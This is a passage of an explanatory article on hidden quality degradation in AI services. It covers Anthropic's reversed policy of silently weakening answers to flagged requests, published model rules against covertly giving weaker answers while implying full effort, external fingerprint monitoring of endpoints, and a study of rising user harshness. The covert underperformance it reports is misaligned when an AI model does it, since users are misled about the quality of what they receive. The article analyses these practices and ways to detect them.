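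Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but in a 319-page document, and she couldn't tell from it whether the policy had affected a particular answer. The company gives a more specific security argument than most, identifying whom it wants to stop and how they might get around a visible safeguard. But it had already made its limits on cybersecurity and biology visible.

On 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Under the revised policy, its apps pass a flagged request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 at the time of release, and tell the user which model is answering. Software that uses the model directly gets a refusal with a stated reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the system. The change is still better for most users, because they can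 contest a mistake they can see.

The episode also makes Anthropic's denials less reassuring. In its September 2025 status notice, the company said it never intentionally degrades model quality "as a result of demand or other factors". Since June 2026, a user who gets a run of bad answers has reason to suspect a hidden policy, even if the cause is a bug.

### Rules for a model that doesn't know

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules against this kind of behaviour by their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows the model to decline all or part of a task without giving reasons. But Claude should make clear that it isn't helping fully, and should not deliberately give a weaker answer while implying that it is doing its best. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should by default not mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding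 information that would materially change the user's understanding. They should also be open about their capabilities and actions.

A model can follow these rules only if it has information about the weakening. If the company adds an instruction to the prompt, the model can read it and could mention it. A model weakened by steering or altered parameters may not notice, as the injection and compression experiments suggest. Such a model arguably doesn't break the rule, because it doesn't intend to give a weaker answer, but the answer still misleads the user.

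The rule for the model therefore needs a matching rule for its maker. The maker could give the model accurate information about any limits, or display a notice that doesn't depend on the model. The notice is safer because it still works if the model omits or misdescribes the limits, and Anthropic adopted this option for Fable.

According to the system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguards made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and led to what looked like distress. The version Anthropic launched didn't increase these signs. That may have been better for the model, but it left users with fewer clues that something was interfering with its answers.

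### Checking from outside with fingerprints

Users don't have to rely entirely on the maker. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) presents Stability Monitor, which works without access to a model's parameters. It repeatedly asks the model the same questions and checks whether the answers change. ZDNet Korea, in an article it says was written with AI tools, reports that each "fingerprint" consists of 800 answers, which the software converts into lists of numbers.

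To compare an old fingerprint with a new one, the software calculates the energy distance,

*D* = 2*A* − *W*₁ − *W*₂,

where *A* is the average distance between an old answer and a new one, *W*₁ the average distance between two old answers, and *W*₂ the average between two new ones. If all three averages are 0.30, *D* is zero. If *A* rises to 0.36 while the others stay the same, *D* is 0.12. To find out whether chance could explain this, the software shuffles the old and new answers together many times and counts how often a random split gives a distance at least as large. It combines the evidence from successive fingerprints, and when that passes a threshold, it records a change and adopts the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

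According to ZDNet Korea, the researchers tested five deliberate changes. The monitor detected four of them at the next fingerprint: a different family of model, a newer version, different software for running the model, and compression from 16 to 8 bits. The fifth, a slight reduction in the randomness of the answers, took 18 fingerprints to detect. Compression leaves hardly any trace in a single answer, but the monitor can detect it because small differences add up over 800 answers.

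The researchers also monitored one model, Kimi K2, at several hosting companies in November 2025. The service run by its developer, Moonshot, stayed stable throughout, while the monitor recorded a change at nearly every fingerprint from another host, DeepInfra. In December, the monitor recorded a change at a third host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had replaced hardware after a server failed.

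A change recorded by the monitor may not be an impairment, since a repair also changes the answers. The monitor could also have missed most of the Claude episodes. At a misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, only about six of 800 answers would have come from the wrong servers. The Claude Code changes didn't affect direct access to the models, so a monitor using that access would have found nothing. General questions would not have triggered Fable's hidden limits. A matching fingerprint also proves little about what is running. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which fingerprints coding agents, cautions that its behavioural evidence can't establish that two models have the same parameters.

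### When the users change

Complaints cover situations that a fixed set of questions leaves out, but they can become more common even when the product hasn't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can choose a winner, declare a tie or call both answers bad. From May 2023 to August 2024, the study followed only pairs of models that stayed the same.

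Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?*, a Polish newspaper article on the study, reports that for the same pairs of models, the share of "both bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Returning voters became harsher, and newcomers were 11.6 points more critical in their first vote than newcomers a year earlier. Across the whole site, where better models kept arriving, the share rose only from 19.4 to 20.6 percent. The trend toward harsher voting persisted across languages and levels of difficulty, and the researchers attribute it to rising expectations.

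For commercial models, the study relies on developers' assurances that dated versions don't change. The Kimi results show that a model with fixed parameters can still behave differently depending on who runs it, so some of the "unchanged" models may have changed a little. But such changes would explain a steady rise only if they went in the same direction across many models.

A rise in complaints can be weak evidence that a service has got worse. Suppose a service gets worse in one month out of ten, and complaints rise in 90 percent of those months but also in half of the others. When complaints rise, the chance that the service has got worse is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17 percent. That is too low to blame the provider, but it is higher than the 10 percent chance in any given month and enough to justify a test.

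The content of a complaint can be much stronger evidence than the number of complaints. Users' higher expectations can't explain Thai characters in an English answer, for example. Anthropic credits detailed, reproducible reports with helping it find the bugs in both 2025 and 2026. A company that depends on a model can prepare such reports by saving some of its own tasks with the model's answers, then rerunning the tasks when staff complain. If it has people rate the new answers, it should mix in the old ones without labels. If the raters mark down both, their standards have probably risen. If they mark down only the new ones, the company has specific evidence to show the provider.
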